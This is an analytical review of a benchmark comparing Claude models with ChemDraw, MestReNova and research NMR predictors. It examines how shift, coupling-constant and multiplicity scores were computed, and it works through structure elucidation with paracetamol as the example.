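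In *From Human Labels to Literature*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of matching to train a shift predictor, and they prove that it reduces to sorting. Take two measured shifts and two predictions. Pairing the lower with the lower and the higher with the higher never gives a larger total gap than pairing them crosswise. Uncrossing such pairs one at a time turns any matching into the one with both lists in ascending order, and the total never rises. So when a tool returns a shift for every atom, the Hungarian algorithm gives the same score as sorting both lists and comparing them line by line.

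They also scored several predictors with and without best matching on NMRShiftDB2, an open database in which chemists have assigned each peak to an atom. Best matching lowered the average errors by roughly 10 to 16% and left the order of the predictors unchanged for both hydrogen and carbon. If the effect was similar in Kamber's test, matching made all five tools look somewhat more accurate than they were but is unlikely to have produced Opus 4.7's lead.

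Kamber's scoring may not have favored Claude, ChemDraw and MestReNova equally. When Jin and colleagues trained a version of their model only on published peak lists, with no assigned spectra, its carbon error was 1.52 ppm atom by atom and 1.29 ppm after matching. The RMSE fell much further, from 4.67 to 3.14 ppm. They explain that the model paired peaks with the wrong atoms early in training and then learned from those pairs, which reinforced the mistakes. Claude presumably learned much of what it knows about NMR from similar peak lists. If it swaps the shifts of different atoms more often than ChemDraw or MestReNova does, Kamber's scoring would not show it.

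This matters most in crowded regions of the spectrum. In *Physical probes expose and alleviate chemical-environment collapse in molecular representations*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used matching to assign the carbon peaks in published spectra. They found it unreliable when a predictor's error is large compared with the range of shifts for that type of atom. Their procedure discards uncertain matches, a step Kamber's lacks.

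Comparing sorted lists may be enough for a chemist who only wants to know whether a measured spectrum fits the expected product. But Kamber also says Claude can now check assignments. An assignment matches each peak to the atom that produces it, and the shift scores don't test that matching.

### The hydrogens missing from MestReNova's score

MestReNova's hydrogen error covers only 267 of the 401 atoms. The missing third have overlapping peaks that chemists report as a range, such as 7.65–7.30 ppm for five hydrogens together, which gives no exact position for any of them. Kamber says that MestReNova skips these multiplets when the range is wider than 0.3 ppm, and that its error is therefore not directly comparable with those of tools that cover every atom.

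The description of the method doesn't make clear whether the shift errors leave out multiplets wider than 0.3 ppm for every tool or only for MestReNova. The protocol excludes these multiplets without limiting the rule to MestReNova. But if the rule applied to every tool, no tool's error could cover all 401 hydrogens.

If the other tools did have to predict the wide multiplets, the gap in MestReNova's coverage probably improved its average, because even a perfect prediction can look wrong when the measured value is only a range. A hydrogen at the edge of a 0.4 ppm range is 0.2 ppm from the midpoint, so scoring against the midpoint would give a correct prediction an error of 0.2 ppm.

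Skipping atoms can also make the matching understate errors more. In the two-hydrogen example, suppose the tool had returned only its first prediction, 7.58 ppm for the hydrogen at 7.20 ppm. Best matching would pair that prediction with the hydrogen at 7.60 ppm instead and record a gap of 0.02 ppm.

The share within tolerance has the opposite problem. Kamber describes it as a percentage of the experimental atoms. If that means all 401, MestReNova could score at most 67% on hydrogen, even with perfect predictions. Opus 4.7's lead on this measure would then partly reflect how many hydrogens each tool covered. Scoring all five tools on the same 267 hydrogens would have avoided both problems, but Kamber doesn't report that.

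Opus 4.7 probably still ranks first on average error for hydrogen, since MestReNova had a larger error even though it seems to have had the easier set of atoms. The size of the lead is much less certain. Wide multiplets don't affect the carbon comparison, because chemists normally report each carbon peak as a single number.

### Other shift predictors

Comparing Claude with ChemDraw and MestReNova is a sensible way to test whether it can do what chemists' existing software does. Kamber makes a broader claim, that Claude matches "the strongest dedicated NMR tool" on carbon. MestReNova was the stronger of the two programs tested, but researchers have reported much lower carbon errors for other predictors.

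Kuhn's *Historical NMR shift predictions and bibliography* tabulates published prediction errors from 1990 to June 2026. ChemDraw performs poorly in the table. In a 2002 comparison on taxol, its carbon error was 3.8 ppm, compared with 1.0 ppm for the best program that searched a database by HOSE code. More recent entries include PROSPRE (2024), with a hydrogen error of 0.10 ppm on 272 compounds, and CASCADE-2.0 (2025), with a carbon error of 0.73 ppm on 2,200 molecules.

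The predictor that Jin and colleagues released in January 2026 has the lowest errors on a large and varied set of published spectra. For molecules in chloroform, its average error was 0.0475 ppm on hydrogen, roughly 60% of Opus 4.7's error in Kamber's test, and 0.4775 ppm on carbon, roughly a third of Opus 4.7's.

Its advantage is the amount of training data. Earlier predictors needed spectra in which somebody had assigned every peak, and NMRShiftDB2 has such hydrogen spectra for only about 12,800 molecules and carbon spectra for about 26,900. Jin and colleagues added spectra that other researchers had extracted automatically from chemistry papers. After filtering, they had hydrogen spectra for about 898,000 molecules and carbon spectra for about 704,000, mostly without assignments. They set aside a fifth of these for testing.

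The model is NMRNet, a neural network from *Towards a Unified Benchmark and Framework for Deep Learning-Based Prediction* (2024) that takes a molecule's three-dimensional shape as input and predicts a shift for each atom. For assigned spectra, training adjusted the model to bring each atom's predicted shift closer to its measured shift. For unassigned spectra, training sorted the predicted shifts and the measured shifts, then adjusted the model to bring the two sorted lists closer together. The assigned spectra kept the model from learning the wrong pairings.

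Jin and colleagues also gave the model the solvent. They had 419 test molecules with hydrogen spectra in both chloroform and DMSO. For the chloroform spectra, the error was 0.083 ppm when they named the right solvent and 0.281 ppm when they named DMSO instead. Kamber's decision to name the solvent for every tool was therefore important, although Kamber doesn't say how much ChemDraw and MestReNova use that information.

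### Why errors from different tests can't be ranked

It would be wrong to conclude from these figures that the January predictor is more accurate than Opus 4.7 on Kamber's compounds. A predictor's error depends heavily on the molecules in the test, as the results of Jin and colleagues show for different test sets and scoring methods:

| Test molecules | Scoring | Solvent given | ¹H error (ppm) | ¹³C error (ppm) |
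|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMRShiftDB2 | atom by atom | no | 0.171 | 0.927 |
| NMRShiftDB2 | best matching | no | 0.149 | 0.777 |
| Published spectra, all | best matching | no | 0.056 | 0.506 |
| Published spectra, chloroform only | best matching | yes | 0.048 | 0.478 |
| Published spectra, DMSO only | best matching | yes | 0.066 | 0.676 |
| Published spectra, molecules least like the training data | best matching | no | 0.121 | 1.392 |

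With best matching and no solvent information, the same model's hydrogen error is 0.149 ppm on one collection and 0.056 ppm on another. That difference is larger than the gap between the January predictor and Opus 4.7.

The last row is probably the most relevant to new compounds. Jin and colleagues grouped their test molecules by Tanimoto similarity to the training molecules, which measures how many structural fragments two molecules share on a scale from 0 to 1. They had split the data at random, so most test molecules closely resembled a training molecule. About 68% had a similarity of at least 0.7 to one, and fewer than 2% were below 0.5. For the molecules below 0.5, the errors rose to 0.121 ppm for hydrogen and 1.39 ppm for carbon. The carbon error is about the same as Opus 4.7's 1.37 ppm and the hydrogen error is higher than its 0.079 ppm, but nobody has measured how similar Kamber's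 compounds are to either model's training data.

The chloroform results also show the pattern from the ten-carbon calculation in real data. The carbon MAE is 0.48 ppm but the RMSE is 2.30, nearly five times as large, so there must be a few very large misses among many good predictions. Some of these misses may come from errors in the published data or the automatic extraction rather than from the model.

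Kuhn warns that the choice of training and test sets affects all the figures in the table. The 2002 taxol results show how much the reference data alone can matter. Three programs used HOSE codes with different databases, and their errors were 1.0, 1.7 and 2.7 ppm. *NMRGym* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 269,999 molecules with experimental spectra, similarly argues that without standard protocols and careful separation of training from test data, comparisons are often unfair and test answers leak into training.

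Kuhn's table includes an internal consistency check on 3.3 million published spectra, which gives 0.026 ppm for hydrogen and 0.206 ppm for carbon. These figures presumably reflect how much published measurements disagree with one another, so a predictor can't be expected to do much better. Opus 4.7's hydrogen error is about three times as large as the check's figure, and its carbon error is nearly seven times as large. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ again, but it suggests that carbon prediction has more room to improve.

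The best predictor may also depend on the type of molecule. Fang and colleagues compared CASCADE-2.0, which works from three-dimensional shapes, with their own carbon predictor, which works from SMILES. CASCADE-2.0 was more accurate on a restricted set of molecules whose carbons look equivalent in a drawing but are not, but its errors were larger for more flexible molecules. A flexible molecule constantly changes shape in solution and its spectrum shows the average, so a calculation from a single shape can give equivalent atoms different shifts.

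A newer predictor, MagNET, deals with this by averaging over several shapes. Rowan's *NMR Spectroscopy* describes the method, which the software company launched in July 2026, a month after Anthropic's publication. The developers ran millions of quantum-mechanical calculations and trained a neural network to reproduce the results, reducing a job that can take days to a minute or two. Rowan says quick methods like ChemDraw's aren't accurate enough for most non-trivial identifications, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells access to the new method. Unlike Claude, ChemDraw and MestReNova, MagNET doesn't predict coupling constants.

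### Looking for a direct comparison

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a benchmark in *SpecMol* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025). In 200 of its problems, a model receives a SMILES string and has to produce a spectrum. Shen and colleagues compared general language models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with SpecMol, a small language model they had trained further on chemistry texts and spectra. They also ran MestReNova on the NMR part. They report that SpecMol consistently outperformed the general models across the benchmark, which also covers tasks other than predicting spectra.

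That result doesn't contradict Kamber's, because the comparison didn't include Claude and all the models tested are older than Opus 4.7. The result does show that a small model with the right training could beat much larger general ones at this kind of work. But the comparison also left out NMRNet and all other networks built specifically to predict shifts.

Other benchmarks leave the same gap. *SpecX* (2026) includes a task of predicting spectra from structures, but it tests multimodal language models on answering questions about spectra. *Multi-Agent Closed-Loop Reasoning for Organic Structure Elucidation from Multimodal Spectra* (Xue, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of 0.16 ppm on hydrogen and 1.34 ppm on carbon for a predictor within a larger system. The carbon figure is almost the same as Opus 4.7's, but it comes from a different set of 1,000 molecules.

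A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because Jin and colleagues have released their code and the preprints behind Kamber's compounds are public. The published spectra in Jin and colleagues' training data come from documents dated 2010 to 2024, according to Kuhn's table, so they can't include any of the four preprints, even the early one on spiroketones. The test would work best on 15 of the 20 compounds. The model wasn't trained on compounds like the α-silyl methanesulfonamides, because Jin and colleagues removed molecules containing silicon and other less common elements from their hydrogen and carbon data.

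## Predicting how the peaks split

In the forward test, each tool also had to predict how every hydrogen peak splits and how far apart its lines lie. Claude's widest lead over ChemDraw and MestReNova is on line spacing, but that result is based on far fewer measurements than the shift results.

### Where the splitting comes from

The magnetic influence that splits a peak travels through the bonds between nuclei. Their direct influence on each other through space averages out to zero because molecules in a liquid tumble so fast. As Reich explains in *Spin-Spin Splitting* (2017), a set of course notes from the University of Wisconsin, one nucleus slightly polarizes the electrons in the bonds between it and its neighbour, and those electrons raise or lower the neighbour's energy, depending on which way the first nucleus points. The effect fades quickly with distance, so hydrogens two or three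 bonds apart usually split each other's peaks visibly, but those four or more bonds apart usually don't unless a double bond or an aromatic ring lies between them.

The coupling constant *J* measures the strength of this interaction. It is a property of the molecule and doesn't change with the magnet's strength, so chemists give it in hertz. Suppose an instrument running at 400 MHz records two lines 0.020 ppm apart. One ppm is 400 Hz on that instrument, so *J* = 0.020 × 400 = 8.0 Hz. At 600 MHz the two lines would still be 8.0 Hz apart, which is only 0.013 ppm.

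A hydrogen with two different neighbours can have two different coupling constants. One neighbour splits its peak into two lines and the other splits each of those again, which makes a doublet of doublets, written "dd". Reich uses the example of 3,4-dichlorobenzoyl chloride, whose benzene ring has three hydrogens. One hydrogen gives a doublet with *J* = 2.5 Hz, too small for an adjacent hydrogen, so its nearest neighbour must be two positions away. Another gives a doublet with *J* = 8.5 Hz, so it has one adjacent hydrogen. The last gives a doublet of doublets with *J* = 8.5 and 2.3 Hz, so it has one hydrogen adjacent to it and another two positions away. Together, these patterns determine where the other groups sit on the ring.

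Reich gives these typical sizes:

| Pair of hydrogens | Typical *J* (Hz) |
|---|---|
| Same carbon, ordinary CH₂ group | about 12 |
| Same carbon, next to a carbonyl | 16 to 25 |
| Neighbouring carbons in a flexible chain | 6 to 8 |
| Adjacent positions on a benzene ring | 7 to 9 |
| Two positions apart on a benzene ring | 2 to 3 |
| Across a double bond, same side (cis) | about 10 |
| Across a double bond, opposite sides (trans) | about 17 |

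Couplings between hydrogens on the same carbon (geminal couplings) are usually negative, but the sign doesn't affect a simple splitting pattern, so chemists normally report only the size.

For hydrogens on neighbouring carbons, *J* depends heavily on the dihedral angle. Looking straight along the bond between the two carbons, this is the angle between the two carbon–hydrogen bonds, like the angle between the hands of a clock. The relationship is called the Karplus equation after the chemist Martin Karplus, and one version in Reich's notes is

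*J* = 7 − cos θ + 5 cos 2θ

This gives couplings of 13 Hz at 180°, 11 Hz at 0°, 4 Hz at 60° and 2 Hz at 90°. In a flexible chain the carbons rotate quickly, so the spectrum shows an average coupling. A hydrogen in a CH₃ group spends equal time at 60° on one side of a given neighbour, at 60° on the other side and at 180°, so its coupling is (4 + 4 + 13) / 3 = 7 Hz, which is the spacing between the lines in the triplet and quartet of ethyl acetate.

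The value also falls when oxygen or another electron-attracting atom is nearby, or when the two hydrogens are spread apart within the plane of a ring. The textbook chapter *Determination of stereochemistry by spectroscopic methods* (Oxford University Press) gives 8.5 to 11 Hz for the two hydrogens on a double bond in a six-membered ring, 5 to 7 Hz in a five-membered ring and about 1 Hz in a three-membered ring, although the dihedral angle is zero in all three.

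### Telling a cis double bond from a trans one

A double bond can't rotate, so the dihedral angle across it is fixed at 0° for cis hydrogens and 180° for trans hydrogens. 1-Phenylpropene, which has a benzene ring at one end of a double bond and a CH₃ group at the other, exists in both forms. The hydrogen beside the benzene ring appears near 6.4 ppm in both, so its shift doesn't distinguish them. Its coupling to the hydrogen across the double bond does, at about 12 Hz in the cis form and about 16 Hz in the trans form. The shift of that second hydrogen also differs between the forms, by roughly 0.4 ppm, but the CH₃ group splits its peak further and makes it harder to read.

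The textbook chapter describes chemists using the same clue on an unexpected product. After they attached a Boc group to a starting material, it reacted differently with benzaldehyde. The new compound had a doublet at 6.73 ppm with *J* = 16 Hz. That coupling constant was too large for hydrogens on a saturated ring, so the compound had to contain a trans double bond.

The rule is very reliable for comparing the two forms of one compound, but a single measured value can be misleading. Across the compounds in Reich's notes, cis couplings range from 3 to 19 Hz and trans couplings from 12 to 24 Hz. A fluorine on the double bond lowers the trans coupling to 12.7 Hz, which would look like a cis value in many other molecules.

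### Claude's lead on coupling constants

All three Claude models predicted 80 to 84% of the coupling constants to within 0.5 Hz, and their mean errors were about 0.5 Hz. ChemDraw and MestReNova got 26 to 35% within 0.5 Hz, with mean errors of 1.9 to 2.0 Hz.

Half a hertz is a strict tolerance, since a program that is off by 2 Hz can still usually distinguish cis from trans, or an adjacent hydrogen on a benzene ring from one two positions away. The extra accuracy is more useful for working out which groups of peaks split each other, because those groups must have the same spacing. If a program predicts couplings of 7.1 and 8.4 Hz for two overlapping groups, a chemist can match each group to its partner only if the predictions are accurate to within about 1 Hz.

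Part of ChemDraw's error comes from what Kamber calls template defaults, stock values that the program uses instead of calculating one for the molecule. One default, 12.4 Hz for two hydrogens on the same carbon, accounts for 5 of the 31 coupling constants that ChemDraw predicted. Reich gives the same magnitude for methane, the simplest case. The real coupling is usually at least 16 Hz next to a carbonyl, where the spiroketones in the test have CH₂ groups. If each of the five predictions were 5 Hz too low, together they would add about 0.8 Hz (5 × 5 / 31) to ChemDraw's mean error, around 40% of the total. Kamber describes the 12.4 Hz value as the most visible error on aromatic systems, but it can't belong to the aromatic rings themselves, because a carbon in such a ring carries at most one hydrogen.

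ChemDraw also predicts couplings of 7.0 to 7.1 Hz between adjacent hydrogens on aromatic rings. If the measured value were 8.5 Hz, as in dichlorobenzoyl chloride, that prediction would be off by about 1.4 Hz. A chemist would still correctly read it as a sign of adjacent hydrogens, so some of ChemDraw's failures on the 0.5 Hz test would do little harm in practice.

### How few couplings the result covers

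The 20 compounds gave only 33 coupling measurements, compared with 401 hydrogens for the shifts. Kamber pooled the three runs of each Claude model, so a Claude percentage can cover up to 99 predictions, but the runs all predict the same 33 measurements. For a tool with 31 predictions, the difference between 26% and 35% is three couplings.

Each coupling shows up in the peaks of both partners, so if the published lists give both values and Kamber counted both, the 33 points could represent as few as 17 separate couplings.

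The lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the points are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 66 to 91% for 27 correct out of 33, and roughly 21 to 53% for 11 out of 31. Even with half as many independent points, the gap would be about three standard errors. The size of the lead on other kinds of molecule is much harder to estimate, because similar compounds within a family will repeat the same few couplings.

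The 33 points are probably also among the easier ones. A chemist reports a coupling constant, rather than just "m", only when the lines are clear enough to measure. Simple patterns also require the coupled hydrogens to have well-separated shifts. Reich puts the practical minimum separation at about three times *J*, below which the line spacings may not give true coupling constants. The crowded peaks that are hardest to interpret therefore contribute little or nothing to the score.

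### Why textbook values could be enough

A language model could do well on this test without working out any angles. Most couplings in ordinary organic molecules belong to a few familiar types with narrow ranges, and chemistry papers print thousands of them next to the names of the compounds. Reich's table gives the coupling in an ethyl group as 7.23 Hz when the group is attached to chlorine, 6.97 Hz for OH, and 8.0 Hz for silicon with other ethyl groups. A model that had memorized the silicon value could predict that coupling well in any compound with a triethylsilyl group, and the elucidation set has at least two such compounds.

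The tables that students use wouldn't be precise enough to predict splittings within 0.5 Hz, as Claude did. WebAssign's *reference signals for 1H NMR*, for example, gives 4 to 12 Hz for cis double bonds and 12 to 18 Hz for trans ones. Claude must have learned something more precise, most likely from the peak lists in papers.

The similar scores of the three Claude models fit this explanation. Sonnet 4.6 was far behind Opus 4.7 on the difficult NH shift but matched it on couplings, which would be expected if the task mainly requires recalling common values, which all three models can do. ChemDraw's defaults are a kind of lookup table, but apparently a coarse one. Kamber could have tested the explanation by scoring a detailed lookup table on the same 33 points.

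Rigid rings would be a better test of whether Claude can work out a coupling constant from a structure, because the value there depends on the molecule's exact shape. In a chair-shaped six-membered ring, two neighbouring hydrogens that both point along the ring's axis couple at about 9 to 12 Hz, while other neighbouring pairs couple at only 3 to 4 Hz. Five-membered rings are harder to predict because they flex between many shapes, and the cis coupling can be larger or smaller than the trans one. For these cases, programs such as Janocchio measure the angles in a three-dimensional model and put them into Karplus-type equations. Janocchio's *Coupling Constant Calculation Parameters* also describes a correction for nearby electron-attracting atoms. Kamber didn't include a tool of this type.

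### Scoring the splitting pattern

Kamber scored multiplicity separately, on all 401 hydrogens. Each prediction went into one of four categories:

| Published pattern | Predicted pattern | Score |
|---|---|---|
| dd | dd | exact |
| m | m | exact |
| m | dd | lenient |
| dd | m | wrong |
| dd | t | wrong |
| any | no predicted peak matched to the atom | missing |

A tool isn't penalized for being more specific than the chemist, but it gets no credit for predicting "m" when the chemist reported a definite pattern. Missing predictions also count against a tool here.

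Opus 4.7 had the highest share of exact matches. ChemDraw had a low share, which Kamber calls a scoring artifact because ChemDraw routinely predicts a definite pattern where the chemists wrote only "m" (multiplet). Those predictions count as lenient matches even if they are right, and the published list doesn't show whether they are.

The effect could be large. MestReNova's shift score left out 134 hydrogens in multiplets wider than 0.3 ppm, and chemists would normally report such peaks as "m". If they did so for all 134, a tool that always predicted a definite pattern could get at most 267 of the 401 hydrogens exactly right, or 67%.

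The same scoring rule probably helps Claude. Whether a chemist writes "m" depends on the instrument, which other peaks overlap and how carefully the chemist analyzes the peak. A model trained on many published peak lists can learn when chemists tend to write "m" and get credit for an exact match. Opus 4.7's first place therefore shows that it is good at predicting what a chemist will report, which is useful for checking a spectrum against a paper. The ranking is weaker evidence that Opus 4.7 works out the splitting better than ChemDraw does. Adding the exact and lenient shares would be fairer to ChemDraw, but it would also give credit for definite patterns that are wrong.

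Even a definite published pattern can be unreliable. Reich complains that some chemists call a doublet of doublets ("dd") a "quartet" because it has four lines. A tool that correctly predicted "dd" for such a peak would be marked wrong.

### The 80% figure in the press

Some coverage confused the result for splitting patterns with the result for the spacing between lines. Noqta's *Claude Opus 4.7 Matches Dedicated Chemistry Software on NMR Spectroscopy* (2026) twice gives the spacing figures, about 80% against 26 to 35%, as accuracy on splitting patterns. AI Beat (2026) correctly describes the figure as being for spacing but introduces it as a result on "multiplet prediction". The two results are easy to confuse because Anthropic's post puts both in one sentence and gives a percentage only for the spacing.

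The 80% is the share of coupling constants predicted to within 0.5 Hz. A tool that predicted a triplet with *J* = 7.1 Hz for a quartet with *J* = 7.1 Hz would get the coupling constant right but the pattern wrong. Anthropic's post says only that Opus 4.7 matched the published pattern more often than any other tool, and Kamber shows the percentages in a bar chart.

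## Working out a structure from its spectrum

Forward prediction produces one spectrum from one structure, whereas structure elucidation requires searching a huge number of possible structures for the one that fits the spectrum. Hu, Tubb and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the limits of one-dimensional NMR spectroscopy for automated structure elucidation*, put the number of possible molecules at about 10¹⁵ for 20 non-hydrogen atoms and 10³⁷ for 40. HRMS narrows the search to one molecular formula, but very many structures can share that formula. For example, the painkiller paracetamol, the amino acid phenylglycine and 4-ethylnitrobenzene are all C₈H₉NO₂.

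Mistakes also matter more when working from spectrum to structure, because a proposed structure with one group in the wrong place is a different compound, while a predicted spectrum that misses one carbon by 5 ppm can still be useful.

Errors in forward prediction also affect elucidation when a program ranks candidate structures by their predicted spectra. *NMR-Solver* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program. For one strained molecule, the predicted shifts were far from the measured ones, and the program ranked a wrong structure above the correct one because its predicted spectrum happened to fit better.

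### A worked example: paracetamol

Suppose HRMS gives the formula C₈H₉NO₂, and the spectra in DMSO have roughly these peaks:

| Nucleus | Shift (ppm) | Pattern | Hydrogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¹H | 2.0 | singlet | 3 |
| ¹H | 6.7 | doublet, *J* ≈ 9 Hz | 2 |
| ¹H | 7.3 | doublet, *J* ≈ 9 Hz | 2 |
| ¹H | 9.1 | singlet | 1 |
| ¹H | 9.7 | singlet | 1 |
| ¹³C | 24, 115, 121, 131, 153, 168 | one line each | – |

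The molecular formula gives the degree of unsaturation, the number of rings plus double bonds. For a molecule made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, it is (2C + 2 + N − H) / 2, where each letter stands for the number of atoms of that element. Here that is (16 + 2 + 1 − 9) / 2 = 5. Oxygen isn't in the calculation because it forms two bonds, so inserting an oxygen atom into a bond leaves the number of hydrogens unchanged.

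Four hydrogens between 6.5 and 7.5 ppm point to a benzene ring with two groups attached. The ring accounts for four of the five degrees of unsaturation, one for the ring itself and three for its double bonds. The two doublets show that the groups sit opposite each other (the *para* arrangement). In this arrangement the two sides of the ring are mirror images, so the four hydrogens form two matching pairs, and each hydrogen has one adjacent neighbour. Two different groups in any other arrangement would normally give four separate signals. The carbon spectrum fits this structure because it has only six lines for eight carbons, as expected if two pairs of ring carbons give the same signals.

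Removing the ring, C₆H₄, from the formula leaves C₂H₅NO₂. The carbon at 168 ppm is a carbonyl, which accounts for the last degree of unsaturation. The three-hydrogen singlet is a CH₃ group with no hydrogens on the neighbouring atom. It appears at 2.0 ppm, almost the same position as the CH₃ beside the carbonyl in ethyl acetate. Taking away the carbonyl and the CH₃ leaves one nitrogen, one oxygen and two hydrogens, which must give the peaks at 9.1 and 9.7 ppm. A chemist can confirm that these hydrogens are attached to nitrogen or oxygen by adding a drop of heavy water, because its deuterium atoms replace such hydrogens and make their peaks disappear.

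The pieces are now a *para*-substituted ring, a CH₃, a carbonyl, a nitrogen, an oxygen and two exchangeable hydrogens. They fit together in several ways, and the chemist has to exclude every arrangement but one:

| Candidate | How it differs from paracetamol | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| 4-Aminophenyl acetate | CH₃–carbonyl group on oxygen instead of nitrogen | its NH₂ hydrogens would share one peak near 5 ppm |
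| Methyl 4-aminobenzoate | CH₃ on oxygen, carbonyl on the ring | its CH₃ would be near 3.8 ppm |
| 4-Methoxybenzamide | CH₃–oxygen group on the ring | its CH₃ would be near 3.8 ppm |
| 4-Hydroxy-*N*-methylbenzamide | CH₃ on nitrogen, carbonyl on the ring | its CH₃ would be near 2.7 ppm, and the NH would split it |
| 4-Methylbenzohydroxamic acid | CH₃ on the ring, OH on nitrogen | it has no ring carbon near 153 ppm |

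Paracetamol fits all the data. The carbon at 153 ppm is the ring carbon bonded to the OH group, and the acetyl group (CH₃–C=O) is on the nitrogen. A model would return the structure as `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, where lower-case letters are atoms in an aromatic ring and the two 1s mark the atoms whose bond closes the ring.

Each step is simple, but the last one works only if the chemist considers every plausible alternative structure. The closest alternative to paracetamol is 4-aminophenyl acetate. Their CH₃ peaks are only about 0.2 ppm apart, so the chemist has to distinguish the two mainly by their ring hydrogens and their exchangeable hydrogens, which are the hardest to predict.

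### The 15 problems

Opus 4.7 had to solve 15 puzzles of this kind, taken from published preprints. Kamber ran each three times and let the model return up to three ranked candidates as SMILES. Stereochemistry, the arrangement of the atoms in space, didn't count. The model received only the HRMS result and the hydrogen and carbon peak lists for the eight simpler targets. For the seven denser ones, it also received the SMILES of the reaction's starting material, but no reagents, conditions, mechanism or type of product.

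| Targets | Starting material given | Correct on 3 of 3 attempts | Correct on 2 of 3 attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 simpler | no | 8 | 0 | 24 of 24 |
| 7 denser | yes | 4 | 3 | 18 of 21 |

The simpler molecules have a single ring or consist of two recognisable pieces joined together. One combines an iodobenzamide with an oxazolidinone, a five-membered ring that contains oxygen and nitrogen. A solver can work out these structures much like paracetamol's, by identifying each piece from its peaks and then deciding how the pieces connect.

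This is harder for the denser targets, which include pyridazines fused to a second ring, spirocyclic ketones and a sulfonamide with two silicon groups on the same carbon. Fused and spirocyclic rings share atoms, so the pieces don't separate cleanly, and some of the shared atoms have no hydrogen whose splitting would identify their neighbours.

These are strong results for a general-purpose model working from 1D peak lists. The peaks came from real measurements, and published lists leave out a lot of detail. For the roughly 450 literature compounds that Jin and colleagues collected for NMR-Solver, the original chemists described about 41% of the hydrogen peaks only as "m", with no coupling constants.

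### What a perfect score on eight compounds can show

The model solved all eight compounds, but its true success rate could be well below 100%. If it could solve 63% of such compounds, it would solve eight in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025), so 63% is the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval. Counting the 24 attempts as independent would raise the lower end to 86%, but the repeat attempts were on the same eight compounds.

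The way Kamber split the problems adds another uncertainty. Kamber says the choice of prompt depended on structural complexity, but also that accurate prediction on the denser targets "required that additional anchor", so someone must have tried at least some of them without the hint. If targets were moved into the denser group because the model failed on them without the hint, the simpler group contains only targets the model could already solve, and its perfect score is partly a result of the sorting.

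Kamber doesn't report how often the model solved the seven denser targets without the starting material. Anthropic says only that on the densest ones the model could loop through its reasoning without committing to a structure. Its success rate from formula and spectra alone could be as low as 8 of 15 (53%), if it solved none of the seven that way. In *MolQuest*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, all older than Opus 4.7, on 530 problems from the literature, also without giving starting materials. The best model solved about half.

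Failing to answer does less harm than giving a confident wrong answer, because the chemist knows the problem is still open. Kamber doesn't say which of these happened in the three failed attempts with the hint.

Asking three times and taking the majority answer may be a practical safeguard. At least two of the three attempts succeeded on each of the 15 targets, so a chemist who did this would have been right every time, provided the correct structure ranked first in the successful attempts.

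### Whether the right structure had to rank first

Kamber doesn't say whether the model's first choice had to match the published structure for an attempt to count as correct. If a match in second or third place also counted, the test was easier than it appears from the scores.

Extra candidates are especially useful when the main doubt is where a group sits on a ring. Two groups on a benzene ring can be adjacent, separated by one carbon or opposite each other, so three candidates can cover every possibility. In one case from *Crucible* (2026), a benchmark that also supplied 2D data, a model that was allowed three answers submitted its preferred structure "plus two fallback regioisomers", meaning molecules with the same groups in different positions.

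A structure-elucidation program's score can depend a lot on whether the correct structure must be its first choice or only appear in its list of candidates. NMR-Solver ranked the correct structure first for 52.9% of the literature compounds and in its top ten for 67.3%. Hu and colleagues sampled 15 structures from their 2025 model for each test molecule. The correct structure was among the 15 in 60.4% of cases, but the model ranked it first by probability in only 48.3%. So in about a fifth of the cases where the model had found the correct structure, it ranked another one higher. This loss would probably be smaller with a list of three.

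Ranking matters because a chemist given a shortlist still has to work out which candidate is correct. If the three candidates are regioisomers, telling them apart was the reason for using the spectrum.

### How much a starting material narrows the search

Paracetamol also shows how much knowing the starting material can help. Chemists make it by treating 4-aminophenol, C₆H₇NO, with acetic anhydride. The product has C₂H₂O more than the starting material, which fits an acetyl group (C₂H₃O) replacing one hydrogen. If the rest of the molecule is unchanged, the ring and its *para* arrangement are already known. That leaves four candidates, with the acetyl group on the nitrogen, the oxygen or one of two kinds of ring carbon. A chemist who knows that amines usually react faster than phenols would pick paracetamol without looking at a spectrum.

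The same shortcut may work for some of the seven denser targets. The silicon compounds come from a preprint about attaching silicon to the carbon next to a sulfonyl group. If the hint was the sulfonamide before silicon was attached, the product with one triethylsilyl group has C₆H₁₄Si more than the hint. A model could infer from the two formulas that a triethylsilyl group had replaced a hydrogen, and would then only have to work out where.

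The hint probably helped less with the fused pyridazines. The poster by Kordubailo and colleagues describes making them from two molecules. One is a tetrazine, a ring with four nitrogens, and the other is an alcohol or amine with a carbon–carbon triple bond. The two combine and release nitrogen gas. Kamber refers to a single starting material and doesn't say which of the two it was. If it was the tetrazine, the model still had to infer the entire other molecule and the loss of two nitrogen atoms.

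Kamber reports no control in which the model received the formula and the starting material without any peaks, which would have shown how much of the success came from the spectra. Three attempts at each of the seven targets would have taken only 21 more prompts. Giving the hint for the eight simpler targets, or giving the wrong starting material, would also have been informative. Without these controls, the result of 18 out of 21 measures how well Claude combines chemical knowledge with a spectrum, but not how much reading the spectrum contributed.

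### Stanford's study of precursors as context

*Context-Aware Automated NMR Structure Elucidation* (Hu, Tubb and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University, includes the kind of control that Kamber's test lacks. The researchers trained a neural network to use both a molecule's spectrum and its precursors, the compounds a chemist might make it from.

They started from their 2025 model, which takes hydrogen and carbon spectra and writes a SMILES string, and from its dataset of about two million molecules with up to 40 non-hydrogen atoms. The spectra were simulated with ACD/Labs prediction software. To get precursors, they ran each molecule through AiZynthExpander, a program that works backwards from a product to compounds that could react to form it. It then broke those compounds down in the same way, for up to five steps. They generated five branching trees of possible routes for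 each molecule, each starting with a different first disconnection.

During training, the network saw a spectrum with one randomly chosen set of precursors from these trees. A quarter of the time it saw no precursors, so that it would still learn to work from the spectrum alone. The test set had 201,953 molecules that were not in the training set. Hu and colleagues compared the network with a spectrum-only model and a precursor-only model:

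| Input | Right on the first answer | Right within 15 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum only | 38.9% | 60.4% |
| Spectrum and immediate precursors | 85.4% | 95.4% |
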